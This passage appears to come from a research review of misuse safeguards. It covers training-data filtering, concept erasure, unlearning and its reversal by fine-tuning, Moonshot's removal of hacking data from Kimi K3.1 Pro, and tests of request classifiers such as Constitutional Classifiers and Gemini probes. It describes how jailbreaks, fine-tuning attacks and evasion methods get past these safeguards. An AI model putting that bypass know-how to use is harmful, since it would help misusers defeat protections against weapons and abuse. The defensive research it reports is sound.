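They first found that no detector could find all the children. They compared more than 20 methods, which examined the picture, its caption or both. On a test set of pictures of people, the most sensitive method found 93.9% of those that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that did not. On a second test set, another combination did best, finding 92.4% of the pictures that showed a child and wrongly flagging 13.3% of the others. But the researchers estimated that applying it to the full collection would take 11,920 days and cost $23,400, so they used the first method for both collections.

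The smaller collection, CC3M, had 2.3 million pictures of all kinds from the web. The filter removed 27% of them. Only about 7% of the collection showed a child, so roughly three-quarters of the pictures it removed did not. It still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. The larger collection, LAION-Face, had 34 million pictures with human faces, and the filter left about 519,000 pictures of children. In a collection of two billion, a size that developers commonly use, the same detection rate would leave millions.

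The researchers next trained two image generators from scratch for each collection, one with filtering and one without, and kept the rest of the training the same. They used a child wearing glasses as a proxy for CSAM, with glasses standing in for sexual content. The models could learn about glasses from pictures of adults, and glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is as a child.

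Human raters judged the results because whether a picture shows a child is partly a matter of opinion. Each of the 1,135 raters saw 12 images from a single experiment and rated their confidence that each image showed a child wearing glasses. The researchers counted a rating as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

### How many attempts a misuser needs

A model that fails most of the time may still be useful to someone who can keep trying. Creţu and colleagues therefore measured difficulty by the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, and the attempts are independent, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

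1 − (1 − r)^n

The researchers reported the smallest n for which this chance is at least 0.95. For the filtered CC3M model, n was 12. Working backwards gives the success rate of a single attempt:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

More than one image in five was thus a success, so a user would need four or five attempts on average. Eleven attempts at this rate would give a 94% chance of at least one success, just short of the target. A filter that reduced r to 0.1% would raise n to almost 3,000. That would deter most people who type each prompt by hand, but not someone who leaves a program running on their own computer.

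| Filtered model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Apparent age compared with the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from a prepared list | 12 | 9 | 7 to 8 years older |
| Automated search for prompts | 9 | 7 | About 6.5 years older |
| Prepared prompts, after fine-tuning | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | About 3 years older |

The filtered models took only slightly more attempts than the unfiltered ones, but the difference in apparent age was more noticeable. With prepared prompts, raters put the average age at about 15 for the filtered models and between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered ones. Filtering may make a model less useful to some offenders, and some US states set higher penalties for material showing younger children. But a 15-year-old is still a child, so the filter had not removed the ability it was meant to remove.

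Creţu and colleagues attribute the lower numbers for LAION-Face to its size, and expect commercial models, which learn from far more data, to be even easier to misuse. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the two filtered collections also differed in the share of children left in them, about 0.6% for CC3M and 2% for LAION-Face. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share matters more than the count. When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into collections of 8 million and 1 million, 20.6% and 26.2% of the models' outputs were unsafe. If the same is true of children, a detector that missed a larger proportion of them would weaken the filter at any collection size, but a larger collection alone would not.

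Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After brief further training on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. In a smaller test, the researchers adapted filtered and unfiltered models to draw particular children and found no significant difference in whether the children were recognisable. That test involved only three children and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect. It is still relevant to fake images of real children, where the misuser supplies the likeness and relies less on the model's general ability to depict children.

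To test whether a better detector would solve the problem, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was certain to be missing from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model could not draw it from its name or from any of 20 descriptions. After fine-tuning on pictures of the character, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images. The name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled, and the model succeeded in 85 images.

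In this test, perfect filtering stopped people who could only type prompts, but not people who could alter the model. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight ones. "None" slightly overstates their results, because the apparent age did not return fully to normal, and some people will not know how to fine-tune a model. But those people can use a copy that someone else has altered.

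### What else disappears from the model

A filter that removes images of children also removes whatever tends to appear alongside them. Creţu and colleagues tested three related concepts using single-word prompts.

The largest loss was in drawing playgrounds. The filtered LAION-Face model was much less likely to draw one, probably because nearly every playground in a collection of pictures with faces has a child in it. The filtered CC3M model had no significant difficulty, since more than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained. Women's faces and bodies remained easy to draw, but mothers looked about 9 to 12 years older, and the LAION-Face model more often drew women and mothers as paintings or in other artistic styles rather than as photographs.

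To see whether false positives caused these changes, the researchers trained more models with a filter that wrongly flagged fewer pictures. The mothers in the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, but the CC3M model had trouble generating playgrounds. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from removing pictures of children, and a more accurate detector would not prevent it.

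Most of these changes did not show up in the usual measure of quality, which compares a large set of generated images with real ones. That score changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons. This is a reason for caution about the finding in *No Safe Dose* that filtering did no damage, which also relied on averages over many subjects, because a generator can lose the ability to depict playgrounds and still score well overall. However, the filter in *No Safe Dose* removed just over 1% of the images, compared with more than a quarter here, so it probably did less damage.

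Larger collections should reduce the problem, because more pictures of each related concept would survive. Creţu and colleagues still expect filtering to change how people look in generated images. If a filter removes pictures of young mothers more often than pictures of older ones, the remaining pictures will be skewed toward older mothers, however many there are.

### What a proxy and a small model can show

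The two models in each pair started with the same weights and were trained on their data in the same order, so the same prompt often gave nearly the same picture, except that the person looked older. This makes it fairly certain that filtering caused the differences.

It is less certain that the results apply to CSAM. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while sexual content involves whole bodies and poses. A model that easily combines a child with glasses might still fail at the more complex combination, in which case filtering would work better than the experiment suggests. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check this. Their proxy also leaves out pictures without a face. Friedrich and colleagues likewise warn that their "unsafe" label is not evidence about whether a model can produce illegal material.

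The size of the models is a lesser concern. Filtering failed even though these models were much less capable than commercial ones, and a more capable model would probably be better at combining concepts. If filtering had succeeded, the result would have been harder to extend to larger models, because the small ones might have been too weak to draw what the researchers asked for. Friedrich and colleagues found almost the same rates in a model three times the size of their main one, but it was still small by industry standards.

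Both experiments also tested models without the other safeguards that a hosted service would have. A user with a private copy of the model can make 12 attempts quickly, but a hosted service can monitor them. If the service adds a classifier that catches 90% of the successful images, and the classifier's mistakes are independent of the model's, the success rate of each attempt falls from 22% to 2.2% and the number of attempts needed rises from 12 to about 135. By then the classifier would have blocked about 27 images from the same user, which is ample reason to review the account. The user could spread the attempts over several accounts, as Creţu and colleagues point out. Still, a filter that is weak alone may be useful on a hosted service, because every reduction in r gives the other safeguards more chances to catch the user.

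### Concept erasure

When a developer discovers a problem after training, concept erasure is much faster than retraining the model on filtered data. Researchers have mostly studied it in diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps, guided by the prompt. Erasure methods usually alter the layers that connect the words of the prompt to the emerging picture. One common approach fine-tunes these layers until a request for the unwanted concept gives the same result as a neutral request. The prompt "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" might then produce an ordinary painting.

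Because the change is small, it can take very little computing time. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single processor, with little effect on the celebrities it was supposed to keep. A developer could use a similar method to respond to a complaint the same day and could restore the old weights if it caused problems, neither of which is possible with filtering.

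Erasure's weakness is that the model may still be able to draw the concept even though the usual words no longer produce it, much as language models often retain knowledge after unlearning. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that erasure was reliable against basic prompts, but that concepts often came back when testers used inputs other than ordinary text. With full access to the model, testers recovered the concept more than 90% of the time in some cases. The paper also cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few examples revived erased concepts. Researchers got a model to draw Sprigatito too, but they had to teach it a concept it had never seen, whereas an erased concept may still be in the model.

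Some erased concepts return without any special access to the model. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a model whose developers had erased Van Gogh's style still used it when asked for a painting of a starry night. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "car" did not erase "red car", and that erasing "red car" spoiled pictures of red buses. Developers face the same difficulty when deciding how much data to remove to stop a model from generating Spider-Man.

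*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that erasing a concept can also distort others that look similar or are related in meaning. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), some methods for erasing Van Gogh also interfered with Picasso and, less predictably, with churches. The extent varied considerably between methods, so this damage is not inevitable, but a developer would have to test many unrelated subjects to find it.

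For misuse, nudity is a more relevant test than painting styles. An image generator's output depends on random noise as well as the prompt, so a model that produces a harmless picture on the first attempt may produce a nude on the next. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) therefore tested 100 prompts with 20 different starting points each. Five students labelled the 20,000 images from ten methods. The paper's own technique, added to two existing methods, produced the fewest nudes, and the human labels agreed with those of automatic detectors. The improvement is encouraging, but the paper was evaluating its own technique, and only in models that nobody had fine-tuned afterwards.

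Erasure methods are difficult to compare fairly. According to *EMMA* (2025), which tests erasure across five kinds of concept, the field has no standard evaluation, and most earlier benchmarks covered fewer than 80 concepts. Success with one kind of concept may not carry over to another. A celebrity has a name and a recognisable face, so it is fairly clear what to erase and how to check the result. Nudity is harder to define because it has no single name and overlaps with medicine, classical art and swimwear. Erasure may work well enough for a hosted service that wants to stop users from requesting a particular celebrity by name, but it is a much less promising way to stop people from generating nudes with an open-weight model.

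## Experiments on removing knowledge from language models

Removing abilities has worked better in language models than in image generators, at least when the ability depends on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without text about dangerous biology, then tried to teach that material to the models trained without it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words).

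### Filtering out dangerous biology

Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a capable model would take a great deal of computing power, so the researchers designed a filter with two stages. They first had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A text search then looked for these terms, and documents containing fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. This cleared about 92% of documents with almost no computation. A small classifier examined the rest and discarded those that were about sensitive biology, keeping harmless documents that happened to mention pathogens. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model.

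However, the researchers relied mostly on the first stage to filter the data for their models. For the main training data, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the search flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the model, on a final batch of 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5%. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their results come largely from a crude filter that discarded many harmless documents.

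Testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons directly would be dangerous, so O'Brien and colleagues used a proxy called WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that is close to what a weapons maker would need. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers made two stricter versions. In the first, they dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. In the second, which had 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so that it could not compare the choices.

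The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the choices. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning, reduced the scores further. It fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text while leaving its processing of other text intact. Neither method caused a noticeable loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension outside biology. Average scores can hide narrow gaps, as they did when Creţu and colleagues' image generators became worse at generating playgrounds. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

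### Trying to put the knowledge back

If nobody could alter the models, there would be little reason to prefer filtering to circuit breaking, which doesn't require training a new model. But filtering proved much more durable when O'Brien and colleagues acted as attackers with a copy of the weights. They fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 biology documents that had supplied the list of terms, going through them twice, for a total of about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier defences had consistently failed within several hundred steps. None of the attacks in the previous studies they compared with theirs had lasted as long.

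Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning, which can accidentally undo a safeguard. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

The 10,000-step attack needed little computing power, taking about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the greater obstacle is finding suitable text. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless. Text about dangerous methods would be harder to obtain, and an attacker without expertise could not easily tell whether it was accurate. An attacker who assembled it would already have much of the information they wanted from the model. But nobody has measured how much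 a fine-tuning attack depends on the quality of the text, so a cheaper collection might work better than the researchers expect.

The same team built the defence and attacked it, and a better attack might need fewer steps. One attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by changing the numbers inside each model as it processed a question. It failed when the models could not compare the answers, which suggests that it had improved their guessing rather than revealed hidden knowledge. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one scored 50% on the original test.

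The researchers also trained models on false biology. They had another language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors, expecting that a model trained on errors would be harder to correct than one with no knowledge of the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents may still have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

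### Supplying the missing text

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it if the prompt includes a document containing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers, which were meant to be difficult for a non-expert but trivial for one who had read the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject, whether the information comes from training or from the prompt.

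Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against more attacks than either did alone. But none of the defences tested, including the combination, stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

If a search engine can find a passage that answers a misuser's question, the misuser can read it without a model. A model helps more when the source is long or technical, because it can explain the source and apply it to the misuser's problem.

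A filtered model can still use sensitive information from documents it is given, and on a hosted service this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give everyone a filtered model but connect it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then regain much of what the filter had removed, and the developer could withdraw access from anyone who abused it. With an open-weight model, no one can control which documents a user supplies.

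### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents wastes text. An article about indoor farming may contain a single sentence on *E. coli*, and the developer has to keep or discard all of it. Keeping the article is also a problem, because models can learn from fragments. The early language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens in the training data. They used a classifier to mark tokens related to the unwanted subject and tried two ways of handling them. In loss masking, the model can read the marked tokens as context, but training does not teach it to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

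The models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have any dangerous skills, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject that should show whether the filter was removing too much. In models with 521 million parameters, they varied the strictness of the filters to remove between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

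Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown in computing power. Suppose that training a filtered model takes an amount of computing power C, and that an unfiltered model could learn to predict medical articles equally well with a smaller amount C₀. Then:

Compute slowdown = C ÷ C₀

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

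The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. The models spanned only about a hundredfold range of computing power, so the calculation seems to extend the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one. The difference was also less dramatic in other tests. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two sets of medical exam questions down to around chance. Token filtering did much more damage to the models' written answers to health questions, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other subjects.

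Token filtering depends heavily on the accuracy of the classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold, but this discarded more harmless text and made the models less capable in general.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, restoring the knowledge after token removal took 13 times as many tokens as after a leading unlearning method. It took three times as many after loss masking, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered whole documents, found a much larger advantage. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that O'Brien and colleagues discarded every document with two suspicious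 terms, while Rathi and Radford set their document filter to balance missed documents against false positives, so more of the unwanted material probably got through.

Larger models may be harder to protect. As the models grew, restoring their medical knowledge took less fine-tuning relative to their original training, and this proportion fell faster after unlearning than after filtering. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. The models in both experiments were far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

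### Which harms filtering suits

In earlier experiments, Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic or otherwise harmful material from training data and then trained the models to behave safely. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models that had seen the material. One explanation is that a model has to recognise abuse to avoid producing it. If the same were true of dangerous knowledge, a developer would have to choose between removing the knowledge and training the model to refuse requests for it.

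Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more reluctant to answer other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

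Rathi and Radford argue that these results are compatible with the earlier ones. Token removal leaves medical terms unfamiliar to the model, which can then learn to refuse whenever it encounters such terms. Recognising toxicity is harder because an insult can consist entirely of common words. Relying on unfamiliarity also limits refusal training. The filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

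O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge and what they call propensities. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small part of its training data. Propensities, such as a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests, require no precise knowledge. When they tested models from Maini and colleagues' experiment, they found that filtering out toxic text had not made the models consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They therefore hypothesize that filtering can durably remove knowledge but not propensities.

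If they are right, filtering is a promising way to stop models from helping with biological weapons but a poor way to stop them from writing harassment or scam messages, which need only ordinary language. Friedrich and colleagues' filtering likewise had no significant effect on hateful images.

### Why unlearning wears off

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a large model again on filtered data, but most methods do not last.

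If a model relearns a subject from new documents after unlearning it, it may have kept some of its old knowledge, or the documents may have taught it everything. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test to distinguish these explanations. They split a set of facts into two parts, T and V, so that knowing one part gives as little information as possible about the other. They unlearn both parts, fine-tune the model on T, and then test it on V. If its scores on V recover, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the fine-tuning text did not contain it. When they tested leading unlearning methods, fine-tuning recovered over 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge.

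Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used this test to compare old and new methods on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They put 80% of the facts in T and 20% in V. The table gives the percentage of four-option multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly.

| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after fine-tuning | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after fine-tuning |
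|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, reduced the cybersecurity score by 28.9 points, but fine-tuning restored 25.9 of them, or 90%. RMU also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 65.1% to 52.8%, so legitimate users would lose a great deal for little lasting protection. With the combination in the last row, fine-tuning restored only 18% of the lost cybersecurity score and 9% of the lost biology score, and the general knowledge score hardly changed.

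Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by examining how a model represents text. The model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and these lists vary mostly along a few main directions, which many texts share. Older unlearning methods mostly change the model along these directions. Because related texts share them, fine-tuning on some of the forgotten material reverses this change and restores the rest.

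For a direction in which the representations have variance v, they estimate that after T steps of fine-tuning (here T is a number of steps, not a set of facts) the share of the change that has been undone is:

Share undone ≈ 1 − e^(−cvT)

where c is a positive constant. For example, suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time fine-tuning has undone 99% of the change in the first, it has undone only about 4.5% of the change in the second. CIR, which dates from 2025, and MCU, Xiao and colleagues' own technique, both steer unlearning away from the main directions and into smaller ones that are harder to reverse.

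These results are better than those of the methods that Casper and colleagues reviewed, but according to the formula, fine-tuning with 100 times as many steps would undo 99% of the change in the smaller direction too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, because the training signals from different examples tend to cancel out along the smaller directions. Other researchers have not yet established how long the protection lasts against a determined attacker, and the main experiments did not cover other ways of recovering knowledge, such as hostile prompts.

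In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to mid-2026 and concluded that no kind of unlearning they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one trained without the material. They consider suppressing the material enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text in ordinary use, but not enough to keep dangerous knowledge from an attacker who may have the model's weights. Unlearning can still help a company that hosts its own model, because users cannot undo it by fine-tuning unless the company lets them.

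### Reducing hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments so far used small models and harmless proxies. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied data removal to a much larger model it was about to release, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, and measured the effect on a dangerous skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data during development because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

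Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as training progressed. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a later phase of training on selected data, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. It removed the security material from both stages but kept general programming tasks.

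Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning the company continued training an existing model. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original training was probably still there, so the result, unlike the work of O'Brien and colleagues, is not a test of removing a subject from the start.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. It gave both versions recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and allowed them three attempts to write a working exploit for each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores alongside those of two other open-weight models.

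| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3, even though Moonshot had taken security material out of the additional training. This gain of 47.7 points was about five times the loss from the removal. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that government evaluators had found K3 well behind leading US models, so it was a modest starting point. General progress in a single release still far outweighed the effect of removing the data.

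This is probably because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. To exploit a vulnerability, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, write a program and fix it when it fails. Legitimate software development requires the same skills. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model did not have to remember much about the vulnerability. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models likewise did well when the prompt contained the necessary information.

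The released model scored slightly below DeepSeek's model, so by Moonshot's measure an attacker could already get better help from another open-weight model. This supports Moonshot's claim that the release did not advance the frontier, and the removal may have kept K3.1 Pro below its rival. However, the removal does little to limit misuse in absolute terms, because the model still solved four out of five tasks. The comparison also does not measure how quickly someone with the weights could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning the model on security tasks.

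### Why filtering lasts longer for some text than for images

Filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' language models, but brief fine-tuning reversed most of its effect in Creţu and colleagues' image generators. The main reason is probably that the material filtered out of the language models' training data is harder to replace. Detailed knowledge of dangerous biology appears in a small number of specialised documents, and finding good ones takes time and expertise. Pictures of children are easy to find, and anyone can judge whether they are suitable for training.

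Recombination is also less of a problem for this kind of text. A language model can combine ideas as an image generator combines visual concepts, but it usually cannot work out a specific experimental result from general knowledge of biology. This may explain why harmless fine-tuning made Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image generator less safe but did not affect the filtered language models. The Wikipedia articles used to fine-tune the language models did not contain the facts they lacked.

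Technical instructions also have to be more accurate than images. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a filtered model has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.8^20, or about 1%. A person using an image generator can pick the best result, so even a model that usually fails may be good enough. But someone who needs a model's help with biology may be unable to tell which of 100 answers is correct.

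This explanation applies only to some of what language models do. A model can practise hacking on ordinary code and check its work by running the program, so scarce data and the difficulty of recognising success give little protection. Toxic messages are even easier to produce, since they need only common words and the sender can see at once whether they are cruel enough. Filtering is therefore likely to last longest when the missing knowledge is rare in ordinary text, has to be exactly right and is difficult for the user to check.

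## Tests of classifiers that block requests and outputs

Where removing training data does little to reduce a skill such as hacking, a developer that hosts its model can instead try to block people from misusing the skill. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published tests of classifiers that do this for text.

### How a hosted service screens a request

An input classifier can score a user's request before the model begins to answer. This classifier is often a smaller language model that the company has fine-tuned to recognise forbidden subjects. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service blocks the request.

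For every token, the main model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether a conversation is harmful. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

An output classifier scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Chat services display answers as the model writes them, so a check at the end would come too late. An exchange classifier does the same but also reads the request, because an answer can look harmless without the request.

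A user whose request is blocked may see a refusal or get an answer from a weaker model. When a request to Claude Fable 5 was blocked, the service notified the user that it had redirected the request to the older Opus 4.8, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

The company can also record the flag. Clifford explains that if filters repeatedly block someone's requests, the company may mark that person as high-risk and then warn them, temporarily reduce their access or ban them. This monitoring can compromise privacy, although a company can study general patterns of misuse without its staff reading individual conversations.

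### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built input and output classifiers for Anthropic's Claude models. They started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each subject. The researchers produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known tricks for evading safeguards, then trained the classifiers on the full set. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

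The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The testers had ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their submissions.

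Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need reliable help with many steps. At the best tester's rate of 60%, the chance of getting full answers to all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This estimate is rough because some steps are harder than others and a partial answer may be enough.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for ordinary use. The researchers therefore made a second version, with a longer list of permitted subjects and a narrower focus on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. Claude's own refusal training stopped 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically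 significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

The favourable results thus came from two different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused nearly half of all requests, and the version with few refusals had faced only automated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic put a classifier-guarded model online for a week and invited the public to break it. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants got the model to answer at least one of eight questions and estimates that they spent 3,700 hours trying. No one had answers to all eight in the first five days, but by the end four people did, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

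### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the input and output together. It was harder to bypass but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they first screened every exchange with a classifier that needs less compute, and passed only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can wrongly flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

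In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers ran this version in the background for a month, recording what it would have blocked. Out of every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the second classifier. The system then combined the two scores to decide, and would have refused about 500.

| Design | Cost relative to the older design | Serious bypasses found | Share of traffic refused |
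|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe (final version) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious bypass here means a method that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The final version had the lowest rate of serious bypasses, but a single discovery in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence of an improvement. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests. The evidence that the final version takes much less compute to run is stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

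Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to computation and that its 0.05% refusal rate is an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, a figure from 2025. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design, and both intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low, and because it includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, the average false-positive rate can hardly be higher.

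Expert testers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Evading a classifier may also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% when researchers used one evasion method, and to 32% when they used another. The wide gap between the two methods suggests that an attacker could find one that reduces performance less.

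### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to identify because they closely resemble requests for help with defensive security work and somewhat resemble those for ordinary programming. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect such requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the probes on requests that differed from the training examples, as real traffic would, and compared the probes with Gemini models simply instructed to judge each request.

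| Type of request | Flagged by the selected probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary programming | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless: programming, with very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless: single questions about security | 7% | 14% | 7% |
| Harmless: long conversations about security | 11% | 20% | 13% |
| Attack: short request | 91% | 91% | 84% |
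| Attack: hidden in a very long prompt | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Attack: spread over a conversation | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Attack: using published jailbreaks | 98% | 91% | 89% |
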